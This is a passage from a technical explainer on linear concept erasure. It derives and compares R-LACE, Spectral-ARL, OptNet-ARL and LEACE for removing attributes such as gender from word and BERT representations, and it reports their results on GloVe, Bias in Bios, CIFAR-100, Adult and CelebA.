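$$\mathcal F_k=\{\,Q \text{ symmetric}:\;\text{all eigenvalues lie in } [0,1],\;\; \mathrm{tr}(Q)=k\,\}.$$

It is the convex hull of the projections of rank $k$, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them all. (The paper writes the constraint for $P$, but a trace of $k$ fits the deleted part $Q$, since $P$ itself has rank $D-k$.)

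With two coordinates and $k=1$, one can draw the Fantope. Its members have the form

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\ b&1-a\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Big(a-\frac12\Big)^2+b^2\le\frac14 ,$$

so the pairs $(a,b)$ fill a disc. The true projections lie on its edge, and the center is $Q=\tfrac12 I$. With that choice, $P$ halves both coordinates. Halving a vector hides nothing, because the adversary can double its weights, so a useful solution has to delete at least one direction entirely.

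R-LACE alternates between the two players. With $L$ for the total loss and $\alpha$ for the step size, it updates

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta},\qquad Q\leftarrow\Pi\Big(Q+\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}\Big),$$

where $\Pi$ moves a matrix to the nearest member of the Fantope. To compute $\Pi$, one finds the eigenvalues, subtracts the same number $\gamma$ from all of them, and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The right $\gamma$ is the one that makes the results add up to $k$, and a simple search by bisection finds it. For instance, suppose that $k=1$ and a step has produced the eigenvalues 1.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting $\gamma=0.35$ gives 0.95, 0.05 and $-0.25$, and after replacing the last with 0 they add up to 1. The eigenvectors stay the same.

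R-LACE ends by rounding the result to a true projection, deleting the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This rounding could in principle undo the solution, but it changed little in a test on GloVe with $k=6$, because six eigenvalues were already close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

Only the set of erasers becomes convex in what Ravfogel and colleagues call a convex relaxation. The eraser still maximizes a convex function, and the alternating steps are not guaranteed to converge. R-LACE therefore needs the regular checks with a fresh classifier described earlier. On GloVe, these checks came after every 1,000 batches in a run of 50,000 steps.

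For a binary concept and $k=1$, we can derive where the search should end. To remove the covariance with the label, $Q$ must have an eigenvalue of 1 in the covariance direction. This accounts for the entire trace, so all other eigenvalues must be 0. On centered data with balanced classes, the perfect solution to the relaxed game is therefore the mean projection, which can be computed with a formula. The gradient search is useful more generally because it also works with other convex losses, such as the hinge loss of the SVM.

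*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the R-LACE objective as a special case of a broader family of linear edits, which can also handle several concepts and their interactions. The framework also connects R-LACE with INLP by replacing INLP's complete deletion with a gradient step that makes the concept harder for the current probe to recover, then refitting the probe.

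### Results on GloVe

Ravfogel and colleagues compared R-LACE with INLP on the 15,000 gender-biased GloVe words. They used 7,350 words for training, 3,150 for choosing settings and 4,500 for testing, and ran each method ten times for every $k$ from 1 to 20. R-LACE brought the accuracy of logistic regression close to chance by deleting a single dimension, while with INLP it had not fallen to the majority-class level after 20.

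*Null It Out* had suggested that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions, because INLP kept finding new ones. There the linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%, about chance, after 35 rounds. The R-LACE result shows that the number of INLP rounds is a poor measure of how many dimensions one has to delete. (*LEACE* later supplied the proof that one is always enough for a binary concept.)

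Erasure also made the words cluster less by gender. Before erasure, k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into clusters, separated the two gender labels perfectly. Deleting one dimension with R-LACE sharply reduced the match between clusters and labels, while INLP and the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced it less.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures stereotyped associations more directly. It takes two groups of words, such as career terms and family terms, and tests whether one is closer to male names and the other to female names. Ravfogel and colleagues compared career with family, mathematics with art, and science with art. They measured the size of each association as a standardized difference, $d$, which was between 1.57 and 1.69 before erasure. After R-LACE deleted one dimension, $d$ was between 0.77 and 0.80. With the two other methods, also limited to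 one dimension, it was between 1.01 and 1.46.

After R-LACE, none of the three associations was statistically significant at the 5% level ($p$-values of 0.06 to 0.07), but about half of each remained. R-LACE had removed a label based on the words "he" and "she", and this label does not capture every way names and occupations can be related.

R-LACE appears to have preserved the words' other meanings. SimLex-999 contains 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The correlation between these ratings and the similarities of the GloVe vectors was 0.399 before erasure and 0.392 after R-LACE. A single INLP round gave 0.395 but left gender easy to predict. When Ravfogel and colleagues listed the nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words, most were the same as before. The three words closest to "ocean" were still "waters", "atlantic" and "sea", while "example" replaced "free" among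 the neighbors of "sample".

### Results on biographies

For *Bias in Bios*, Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography with BERT's last-layer vector for a special marker at the start of the text. They used BERT both as released ("frozen") and after fine-tuning it to predict professions. They fitted the erasers on 255,710 biographies and tested them on 98,344, with three runs for each setting.

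The table shows how accurately a linear probe predicted gender and a linear classifier predicted profession. It also gives two measures of bias based on De-Arteaga and colleagues' gap, which is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies a given profession. The fourth column gives the root mean square of these gaps, and the last column gives the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women.

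| Vectors and eraser | Gender | Profession | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no erasure | 99.8% | 79.9% | 0.029 | 0.840 |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.2% | 79.2% | 0.020 | 0.463 |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 50 dimensions | 53.2% | 76.7% | 0.021 | 0.426 |
| Frozen, INLP, 1 dimension | 99.3% | 79.6% | 0.028 | 0.779 |
| Frozen, INLP, 50 dimensions | 52.0% | 71.3% | 0.022 | 0.338 |
| Fine-tuned, no erasure | 85.4% | 84.7% | 0.026 | 0.816 |
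| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 1 dimension | 53.6% | 83.4% | 0.022 | 0.705 |
| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 100 dimensions | 53.9% | 80.9% | 0.024 | 0.658 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 1 dimension | 96.3% | 85.4% | 0.026 | 0.820 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 100 dimensions | 62.8% | 83.7% | 0.021 | 0.579 |

On the frozen vectors, R-LACE reduced gender accuracy to the majority-class level of 53.5% by deleting one dimension, and profession accuracy fell by less than one point. INLP had to delete many dimensions to reach the same level, and deleting 50 lowered profession accuracy by more than eight points. An earlier version of the paper reports slightly different figures with the same pattern. In that version, R-LACE lowered gender accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5% and profession accuracy from 79.1% to 78.9%, while INLP lowered profession accuracy to 71.9% after deleting 100 dimensions.

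The advantage was smaller on the fine-tuned network. INLP failed to hide gender fully even after removing 100 dimensions, but it preserved the profession slightly better than R-LACE did after removing one. In the table, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender rises from 85.4% before erasure to 96.3% after INLP deletes a dimension. Deleting a dimension cannot give a linear predictor new information, so the probe behind the 85.4% figure was probably not the best possible one. The earlier version of the paper gives 96.9% instead, which is more plausible.

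The profession classifier remained unfair even after gender was hidden from a linear probe. On the frozen vectors, R-LACE cut the combined accuracy gap between men and women by about a third, and INLP did about as well. The gap still correlated with the share of women in a profession, at 0.463 after R-LACE and 0.338 after INLP with 50 dimensions. For the fine-tuned network, R-LACE lowered the correlation only from 0.816 to 0.705. Networks trained with gradient reversal had slightly smaller gaps than the ordinary fine-tuned one in some runs, even though a new probe could still predict gender from them almost perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the link between predicting gender and the accuracy gap is not clear-cut.

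One possible reason is that guardedness describes the dataset as a whole. Suppose some coordinate is higher for women than for men among nurses, but lower for women among surgeons. The two differences can cancel, leaving the overall means equal while gender remains easy to predict within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had recognized this problem in *Null It Out*. In their fair classification experiments, they trained each INLP classifier only on people in one randomly chosen profession, so that the deletions would also hide gender within professions.

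### Other concepts and nonlinear probes

R-LACE also removed more information than INLP when the concept was whether a statement is correct. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested how well this could be predicted from the internal vectors of five language models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. It measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct statement above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Before erasure, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94. R-LACE brought it to between 0.48 and 0.51 in every model by deleting one learned direction. After 32 rounds of INLP, it was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

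All these tests of removal used linear predictors. On GloVe, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained two nonlinear probes after R-LACE, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Both predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. In experiments by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, a nonlinear classifier still reached 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection. A projection that deletes one dimension out of 300 leaves the other 299 unchanged, including any nonlinear pattern in them that depends on gender. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) tries to remove such patterns by playing the one-dimensional game after a nonlinear feature map.

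## How does the regression approach work?

The projection game protects useful information only by limiting how many dimensions the eraser may delete. The regression approach instead specifies what to keep, by adding a third player that predicts a task label $t$. In the 2019 version by Sadeghi and colleagues, Spectral-ARL (spectral adversarial representation learning), all three players are linear. The eraser $M$ minimizes the weighted objective given earlier, $(1-\lambda)J_t-\lambda J_y$, where $J_t$ and $J_y$ are the smallest errors that the task predictor and the adversary can achieve. The formulas for these two errors lead to a formula for the best $M$.

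### The smallest error of each regressor

We subtract the means so that $x$ and the labels average zero. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of $x$, which we assume is invertible. The first step is to whiten the representation by replacing it with $u=C^{-1/2}x$, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For any label $v$, let $K_v=\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)$.

A regressor with free weights can undo any invertible mixing or rescaling of the eraser's outputs. The two errors therefore depend only on which subspace of whitened directions the outputs span, and not on how $M$ combines them. One can always choose outputs of the form $z=G^{\top}u$, where the columns of $G$ are perpendicular unit vectors. These outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the best regression weight for each output is simply its covariance with the label, and each output explains the square of that covariance.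 This gives

$$J_v=\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(v)-\|G^{\top}K_v\|_F^2 ,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error of a constant guess, and the second is the variance that the outputs explain.

### Which directions the eraser keeps

Putting both errors into the objective leaves a constant plus one expression in $G$:

$$\mathrm{tr}(G^{\top}BG),\qquad B=\lambda K_yK_y^{\top}-(1-\lambda)K_tK_t^{\top}.$$

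Let $\beta_i$ be the eigenvalues of $B$ and $v_i$ its unit eigenvectors. The expression equals $\sum_i\beta_iw_i$ with $w_i=\|G^{\top}v_i\|^2$, and every $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The sum is smallest when $w_i=1$ for each negative eigenvalue and $w_i=0$ for each positive one. The best eraser therefore keeps exactly the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. If the user limits the output to $r$ dimensions, the best eraser keeps the eigenvectors with the $r$ most negative eigenvalues.

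This also determines the output dimension. $B$ can be negative only in directions that help predict the task, so there are never more outputs than independent task labels. A task with two classes gives at most one output, and a task with 28 classes gives at most 27.

The objective has an exact solution even though, as Sadeghi and colleagues prove, it is neither convex nor differentiable in the eraser. Multiplying an output by 0.001 changes neither error, because the regressors rescale their weights, but multiplying it by 0 changes both abruptly. Gradient steps would work poorly on such a function. The eigenvalue calculation avoids this problem, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

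### The running example

The representation $(y+n,\;y)$ needs a task that conflicts with hiding $y$. Let $t=(n+y)/\sqrt2$, which depends equally on the noise and on the concept. The differences $x_1-x_2=n$ and $x_2=y$ are already uncorrelated with variance 1, so $u=(n,y)$ is a whitened version of the vector. In these coordinates $K_y=(0,1)$ and $K_t=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and for $\lambda=1/2$

$$B=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

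The eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt2/4$. The eigenvector for the negative one points 22.5 degrees away from the $n$ axis, halfway between $n$ and the task direction at 45 degrees. The eraser's single output is

$$z=0.924\,n+0.383\,y=0.924\,x_1-0.541\,x_2 .$$

It explains $\cos^2 22.5°$, or 85.4%, of the variance of $t$, and $\sin^2 22.5°$, or 14.6%, of the variance of $y$. If $n$ is normally distributed, the sign of $z$ matches $y$ in 66% of cases.

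For other values of $\lambda$, the angle $\varphi$ satisfies $\tan2\varphi=(1-\lambda)/\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Angle from the $n$ axis | Variance of $t$ explained | Variance of $y$ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 100% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 35.8° | 97.4% | 34.2% |
| 1/2 | 22.5° | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| 3/4 | 9.2° | 65.8% | 2.6% |
| approaching 1 | 0° | 50% | 0% |

Moving from $\lambda=0$ to $\lambda=1/4$ removes about a third of the leak and lowers task performance by less than 3%, but removing the final 2.6% of the leak lowers it by nearly 16 points. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, only $n$ remains, which the projection approach also kept.

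The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on how the labels are coded. For example, coding a two-class task as $\pm1$ instead of 0 and 1 multiplies $K_tK_t^{\top}$ by four, which shifts the solution toward the task at the same $\lambda$. It therefore makes more sense to choose a point on the trade-off curve than to set $\lambda$ directly.

### The cone and the four bounds

A whitened direction $g$ is worth keeping by itself when $g^{\top}Bg<0$, that is, when the task variance it explains, weighted by $1-\lambda$, exceeds the concept variance it explains, weighted by $\lambda$. Sadeghi and colleagues picture these directions as a cone. In the running example the cone is a flat double wedge, and the eraser's output lies along its axis. At $\lambda=1/2$ the wedge is 90 degrees wide, running from $-22.5$ to 67.5 degrees. At $\lambda=3/4$ it is 51 degrees wide, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 it narrows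 to the $n$ axis. With more coordinates, planes or larger subspaces may fit inside the cone. The largest subspace that fits has as many dimensions as $B$ has negative eigenvalues, so the output dimension falls as the cone narrows.

The ends of the trade-off can be computed before choosing $\lambda$. Sadeghi and colleagues give two bounds for each error:

- The lowest task error is the one reached with no concern for the concept.
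- The lowest adversary error is the one that remains when the eraser keeps every direction useful for the task and nothing else.
- The highest adversary error is the full variance of the concept.
- The highest task error is the one that remains when the eraser keeps only directions that have no covariance with the concept.

For sensible erasers in the running example, where both labels have variance 1, the task error ranges from 0 to 0.5 and the adversary's error from 0.5 to 1. Other erasers can fall outside these ranges. An eraser that returns its input unchanged lets the adversary reach an error of 0, and one that outputs only zeros leaves a task error of 1.

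The bounds also show when the concept can be removed without hurting the task. The two adversary bounds coincide if $K_t^{\top}K_y=0$, which means the best linear predictions of the task and of the concept are uncorrelated. For example, if $t$ were $n$ instead of $(n+y)/\sqrt2$, the eraser could preserve the task fully and leak nothing about the concept.

At exactly $\lambda=1$, the matrix $B$ has no negative eigenvalues and the formula returns an empty output. Directions with eigenvalue zero then do not affect the objective, and keeping them recovers any task information that is free of the concept.

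### When the trade-off has gaps

Most users would rather state how large the adversary's error should be than pick a value of $\lambda$, so Sadeghi and colleagues find $\lambda$ by bisection. They start at $\lambda=1/2$ and compute the eraser and the adversary's error. They raise $\lambda$ if the error is too low or lower it if the error is too high, and repeat until the error is within a set tolerance of the target.

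The search can fail if the curve has a gap, as a small test case shows. Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) draw points in the plane from four Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 0.2, centered on $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The points around $(0,0)$ are red, those around $(1,1)$ are blue, and the other two clusters are half red and half blue. The task is to reconstruct both coordinates, and the concept to remove is the color.

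The linear solution is easy to derive. Each coordinate has variance $0.25+0.04=0.29$, and the two are uncorrelated. With the colors coded 0 and 1, the eigenvectors of $B$ are the difference $x_1-x_2$ and the sum $x_1+x_2$, with the eigenvalues

$$-0.29\,(1-\lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.108\,\lambda-0.29\,(1-\lambda).$$

The first is always negative, but the second changes sign at $\lambda\approx0.73$. Below that value, the eraser keeps both directions, and a linear regressor explains 43% of the variance in color. Above it, the eraser keeps only the difference and loses half of the variance to be reconstructed. This removes the color entirely, because the difference has the same distribution for red and blue points.

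No value of $\lambda$ gives an intermediate error, so a bisection aimed at one would never stop. This limitation matters little here because any single linear output reconstructs exactly half of the variance, so no linear eraser could use the extra leakage. Reaching an intermediate error would take a nonlinear eraser or added noise.

### Results on images and personal records

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, such as "maple" and "oak", that form 20 larger groups, such as "trees". Sadeghi and colleagues used the groups as the task and the individual classes as the concept. The two conflict severely, because knowing the group narrows the class down to five. At low $\lambda$ the solution had 19 outputs, the maximum for 20 groups, and the number fell to 1 as $\lambda$ increased.

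With 100 equally common classes, a constant guess has a squared error of 0.99. The adversary's error on CIFAR-100 stayed above roughly 0.87, so a linear regressor could recover no more than about an eighth of the variance in the class labels, even from the leakiest solution. On the training images, varying $\lambda$ covered the whole range between the two adversary bounds. Sadeghi and colleagues report that it did not on the test images, because they had estimated the covariances from a finite sample and those of new data differ slightly. The solution is exact only for the covariances used to compute it.

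The conflict is milder for the Extended Yale B face photographs, where the task is to identify 38 people and the concept is which of five directions the light comes from. Five categories occupy at most four dimensions, so the eraser has to remove at most four of the 37 dimensions that the identities can fill. It should therefore have between 33 and 37 outputs for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1.

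For personal records, the usual tests are the German credit data and Adult, a set of 45,222 people with 14 features each. The task on Adult is to predict whether someone earns at least \$50,000 a year without revealing their gender. The linear eraser reduces the 14 features to a single number that gives gender itself almost no weight. In the comparison by Sadeghi and colleagues (2021), freshly trained neural networks predicted both income and gender with 85.0% accuracy from the original features. After Spectral-ARL, they predicted income with 84.1% accuracy and gender with 67.4%, which is the share of the majority class. On the German data, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.3% for creditworthiness and from 87.0% to 80.9% for age, about the level of guessing. Three earlier methods hid the concepts about as well, but reached only 81.3% to 82.3% on income and 72.3% to 72.7% on credit. (The comparison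 lists a kernel eraser among the architectures but calls the method linear in the discussion, so these accuracies may belong to the kernel version.)

The task and the concept are almost uncorrelated in both tests (0.03 for Adult and 0.02 for the German data, according to Sadeghi and colleagues), so an eraser can hide the concept with almost no loss in task performance. The tests therefore do not show how well a method handles a real conflict between the two.

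### OptNet-ARL: a deep eraser with exact regressors

A linear eraser can only recombine features that another network has already extracted. In 2021, Sadeghi and colleagues replaced it with a deep network that takes raw data. Their method, OptNet-ARL, is the exactly solved version of adversarial training in the earlier comparison on the German credit data. It also replaces linear regressors with stronger kernel ridge regressors, which predict an example's label from its similarity to all the others, with a small penalty on large weights. A Gaussian kernel measures this similarity. It equals 1 when the network's outputs for two examples are identical and falls toward 0 as the outputs move apart.

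For a batch of $b$ examples, the kernel gives a $b\times b$ matrix of similarities. After centering, let its eigenvalues be $\kappa_i$ and its unit eigenvectors $q_i$. If $v$ holds the centered labels of the batch and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, the smallest penalized error is

$$J_v=\sum_i\frac{\gamma}{\kappa_i^2+b\gamma}\,(q_i^{\top}v)^2 .$$

An eigenvector with a large $\kappa_i$ assigns similar values to similar outputs. The regressor predicts the part of the labels that lies along such eigenvectors almost perfectly, so this part contributes little to the error. The regressor can't predict any of the part that lies along eigenvectors with $\kappa_i=0$.

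The formula is differentiable, so each training step computes $J_t$ and $J_y$ for the current batch and passes the gradient of $(1-\lambda)J_t-\lambda J_y$ back into the deep eraser. (One equation in the paper swaps the weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, but its main objective has them in this order.) There is no need to train an adversary alongside the eraser. The circling seen in the one-coordinate game cannot arise, because flipping the sign of an output does not change the error of a regressor that is always optimal.

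An exact solution for all $n$ training examples would take time proportional to $n^3$. Working in batches of $b$ examples reduces this to $b^3$ per step, but the adversary is then exact only for the batch. In the Gaussian cluster example, the quality of the trade-off was nearly the same for all batch sizes above 25, up to the full training set of 4,000 points.

The deep eraser has no formula for its output dimension, but a bound can guide the choice. If the output were a free vector and both regressors were linear, the best dimension would be the number of negative eigenvalues of a matrix built from the labels alone, $\lambda \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y-(1-\lambda)\tilde T^{\top}\tilde T$, where the columns of $\tilde Y$ and $\tilde T$ are the centered concept and task labels. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that nonlinear regressors need no more dimensions than linear ones, so they treat this number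 as an upper limit. In the cluster example, the predicted two dimensions worked best. One dimension lost too much information, while 3 to 512 dimensions gave results close to those for two.

### Speed and trade-offs of OptNet-ARL

OptNet-ARL had the clearest advantage where task and concept conflict. Using CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, Sadeghi and colleagues trained the network to detect high cheekbones while hiding whether the person was smiling, two labels with a correlation of 0.45. They ran each method five times and varied $\lambda$. Ordinary adversarial training covered only a small part of the trade-off curve, and its results varied widely between runs. A variant with an extra gradient step, designed to stabilize minimax games, was also unreliable. OptNet-ARL gave consistent curves and better combinations of task accuracy and concealment. A single output dimension,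 which the bound suggests for a two-class task, gave a more stable curve than 128 dimensions.

The method also converged three to five times faster, partly because it needed fewer runs. To obtain a reliable eraser for each of 11 values of $\lambda$, Sadeghi and colleagues needed two runs with OptNet-ARL and five with the gradient-trained methods. Each run was also quicker because there were no extra networks to train.

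On Adult, income accuracy was 83.8% with OptNet-ARL and 83.6% with ordinary adversarial training, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods hid gender. Spectral-ARL did at least as well, with 84.1%. A deep eraser can improve little on the simple solution when features are few and the conflict is weak.

Spectral-ARL was missing from the CelebA comparison because it cannot use raw images and its kernel version scales poorly. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, addressed both problems by taking 256 features per image from a pretrained network and approximating the kernel. The task was again to detect high cheekbones, but the concept was now a combination of age and gender with four categories. Spectral-ARL matched their newer method, which uses a broader measure of dependence, and both did better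 than gradient-trained methods.

### How the two designs differ

The projection approach needs only concept labels, so it suits word vectors. The regression approach needs a task label for every example unless the task is to reconstruct the representation itself, as in the cluster example.

A BERT vector has 768 dimensions, and after R-LACE deletes one, the other 767 are still available for any later use. Spectral-ARL, given the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios* as its task, would keep at most 27 dimensions. Information needed to predict something other than occupation may therefore be lost, even if it had nothing to do with gender. In exchange, the user of the regression approach can decide how much leakage to accept. The projection game has no such setting, because $k$ controls how many dimensions are removed, not how much the task may suffer.

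The projection and regression designs both have exact solutions when the adversary uses squared error. The projection formula finds the direction to delete, while the regression formula solves the whole trade-off between performing the task and removing the concept. For a logistic adversary, Ravfogel and colleagues need a gradient search that may stop at a poor solution. OptNet-ARL lies between these cases because its regressors are exact on each batch, but the quality of its deep eraser depends on which local optimum training reaches.

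For complete linear removal, a squared-error adversary works as well as the logistic regression that a real attacker would use. The adversary's error reaches its maximum only if the covariance between output and label is zero, which for discrete classes is the condition for linear guardedness. Each class needs its own 0-or-1 label, because with a single numerical label such as age, zero covariance with age doesn't imply zero covariance with being over 40.

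When removal is only partial, squared error can badly understate what another predictor recovers. Suppose a single output equals $y$ in 95% of cases and is otherwise $+10$ or $-10$ with equal probability. The rare large values raise its variance to 5.95, so a linear regressor explains only 15% of the variance of $y$, almost the same as in the running example at $\lambda=1/2$ with normal noise. But the sign of this output gives $y$ correctly in 97.5% of cases, compared with 66% in the running example. Logistic regression reaches a loss of about 0.55, compared with 0.61 in the running example and 0.69 for a constant guess. A user who stops at an intermediate $\lambda$ therefore has a guarantee only about squared error.

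Even a nonlinear squared-error adversary does not always make the output independent of the concept. Sadeghi and colleagues prove that if the adversary may use any function, its error is at a maximum exactly when the average of the concept is the same for every value of the output. This amounts to full independence for 0-or-1 labels, because the average is then a probability, but not for numerical concepts in general. In one of their tests, part of the data consists of cosines of random angles, with a little noise, and the matching part of the concept consists of the sines. Every angle is as likely as its negative, which has the same cosine and the opposite sine, so the best squared-error guess for the sine is always zero. But the cosine still reveals the size of the sine. Neither Spectral-ARL nor the gradient-trained methods reached independence at any $\lambda$, since removing the cosines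 would not have increased their adversaries' error.

The remaining difference is that the map need not be an orthogonal projection, but this does not change what information it can keep. For any matrix $M$, let $P$ be the orthogonal projection that sends the same vectors to zero. Then $Mx=MPx$ and $Px=M^{+}Mx$, where $M^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $M$, so each result can be computed from the other. Any linear layer retrained on one can therefore match a layer retrained on the other. The regression approach keeps different information because its objective includes a task and does not fix the number of deleted dimensions.

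The shape of the map does matter when the altered vectors have to stand in for the originals, for instance when they go back into a network that nobody retrains. Suppose that the task is to reconstruct $x$ and that $\lambda$ approaches 1. The eraser then keeps every whitened direction perpendicular to $K_y$, and the best linear reconstruction of the centered vector from its output is

$$C^{1/2}(I-\Pi)\,C^{-1/2}x,$$

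where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of $K_y$. This is the eraser that *LEACE* reaches by another route. It is an oblique projection, which moves vectors along a slanted direction and generally changes them less than an orthogonal one.

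## What does the requirement of an orthogonal projection cost?

An eraser that turns $x$ into $Px+b$ achieves linear guardedness exactly when $PS=0$, where $S=\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$ has one column for each label. This condition determines what $P$ must send to zero, but not what it does to everything else. An orthogonal projection must also keep its output perpendicular to whatever it deletes. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, drops this second requirement so that it can change the vectors as little as linear guardedness allows.

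### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

Subtract the means so that $x$ and $y$ average zero, and let $C$ again be the covariance matrix of $x$, which we assume is invertible. The problem is

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Px-x\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad PS=0 .$$

It becomes easy in the whitened coordinates $u=C^{-1/2}x$, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The original vector is $C^{1/2}u$, and the altered one is $Au$ with $A=PC^{1/2}$. The mean squared change is therefore

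$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(A-C^{1/2})u\big\|^2=\|A-C^{1/2}\|_F^2 ,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. With $K_y=\mathrm{Cov}(u,y)$, the constraint becomes $AK_y=0$, so every row of $A$ must be perpendicular to the columns of $K_y$. The closest such row to a given row of $C^{1/2}$ is the one left after removing its part in the span of $K_y$. If $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto that span, then $A=C^{1/2}(I-\Pi)$ and

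$$P_{\text{LEACE}}=C^{1/2}(I-\Pi)\,C^{-1/2}.$$

Read from right to left, the formula whitens the vector, removes the concept's directions with an orthogonal projection, and undoes the whitening. If the data are not centered, the eraser subtracts the mean first and adds it back at the end.

The derivation treats each row of $A$ separately, so $P_{\text{LEACE}}$ minimizes the change in every coordinate at once. The same matrix is therefore optimal for any weighting of the coordinates. *LEACE* proves that it is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product.

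There is another way to describe the result. Let $\hat y$ be the best linear prediction of the label from $x$. LEACE regresses $x$ on $\hat y$ and keeps the residual. For a concept with two classes, $S$ is a single vector $s$, and the eraser is

$$x\;\longrightarrow\;x-\frac{\hat y}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}\,s,\qquad \hat y=w^{\top}x,\quad w=C^{-1}s .$$

In the running example, $x=(y+n,\,y)$ and $s=(1,1)$. The best prediction of $y$ is the second coordinate, so $w=(0,1)$ and $\hat y=y$. LEACE subtracts $y$ from both coordinates:

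$$(y+n,\;y)\;\longrightarrow\;(n,\;0).$$

The formula combines the directions used by two earlier methods. With squared error, the first round of INLP measures a vector's component along $w$ and subtracts it along $w$, which leaves $(y+n,\,0)$ and fails to hide $y$. Mean projection measures and subtracts along $s$, which leaves $(n/2,\,-n/2)$. LEACE measures along $w$, where the label is easiest to read, and subtracts along $s$, where the class means differ.

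The derivation also works for numerical concepts, but the guarantee then covers only squared error. When there are many labels, the constraint can remove much of the information in the representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second embedding as the concept. If its covariance matrix $S$ with $x$ is square and invertible, only $P=0$ satisfies $PS=0$, so LEACE deletes everything, even if all the covariances are small.

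### Why the best projection is oblique

$P_{\text{LEACE}}$ is a projection because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Orthogonal projections are also symmetric, which $P_{\text{LEACE}}$ in general is not. An orthogonal projection makes the smallest change only if the vectors have to end up in a particular subspace, and linear guardedness does not require that.

In the running example, LEACE changes each coordinate by $y$, so the mean squared change is $1+1=2$. The orthogonal projection changes each coordinate by $y+n/2$, so the mean squared change is $1.25+1.25=2.5$. The extra 0.5 comes from moving the noise $n$, which contains no information about the concept.

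*LEACE* gives an example with a larger gap. Suppose that $x_1$ and $y$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and that $x_2=x_1+y$. Only $x_2$ covaries with $y$, so the orthogonal projection sets $x_2$ to zero, a mean squared change of 2. The oblique projection replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, which partly reconstructs $x_2$ without using the concept, and the mean squared change is only 1.

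For any concept with two classes, the mean squared changes are

$$\text{orthogonal: }\;\frac{s^{\top}Cs}{s^{\top}s},\qquad\qquad \text{LEACE: }\;\frac{s^{\top}s}{s^{\top}C^{-1}s}.$$

The two changes are equal exactly when $s$ is an eigenvector of $C$, and LEACE and mean projection are then the same map. This happens, for example, when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. *MidSteer* (2026) uses this case to connect LEACE with steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding or removing a direction in its internal vectors. If the vectors have mean zero and identity covariance, deleting a concept's steering direction is the same as applying LEACE. The ratio between the two changes can become large when the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others and $s$ combines high-variance and low-variance directions.

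The oblique map also has a disadvantage, because it can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the running example, LEACE turns $(1,-1)$ into $(2,0)$, which is about 1.4 times as long, while mean projection leaves it unchanged. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, the vectors in some layers grew until the network's outputs were no longer numbers. This never happened with orthogonal projections.

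Their remedy is to check whether erasure has increased the total variance. If it has, they replace $P$ with a weighted average of $P$ and an orthogonal projection, choosing the weight that restores the original variance. The new $P$ still satisfies $PS=0$, so the concept remains linearly guarded. In exact arithmetic, LEACE cannot increase the total variance of the data used to fit it, so a likely cause of any increase is numerical error, for instance from a nearly singular covariance matrix.

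### Mean projection and Spectral Attribute Removal

Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), introduced by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, extends mean projection to more than two classes. It finds the directions in which $x$ covaries most with the labels, which are the left singular vectors of $S$, and removes the first $n$ of them with an orthogonal projection. These singular vectors are also the eigenvectors that solve the projection game for partial least squares.

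If $n$ equals the rank of $S$, SAL deletes every direction that has covariance with the labels, which guarantees linear guardedness. A smaller $n$ leaves some covariance. For two classes, the rank is 1 and SAL is identical to mean projection.

LEACE, mean projection and SAL with full rank all send the same subspace to zero, so they keep the same information. In the running example, $(n,0)$ and $(n/2,-n/2)$ both contain only $n$. Requiring the projection to be orthogonal adds distortion, which matters when something fitted to the original vectors has to use the altered ones.

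### LEACE on BERT

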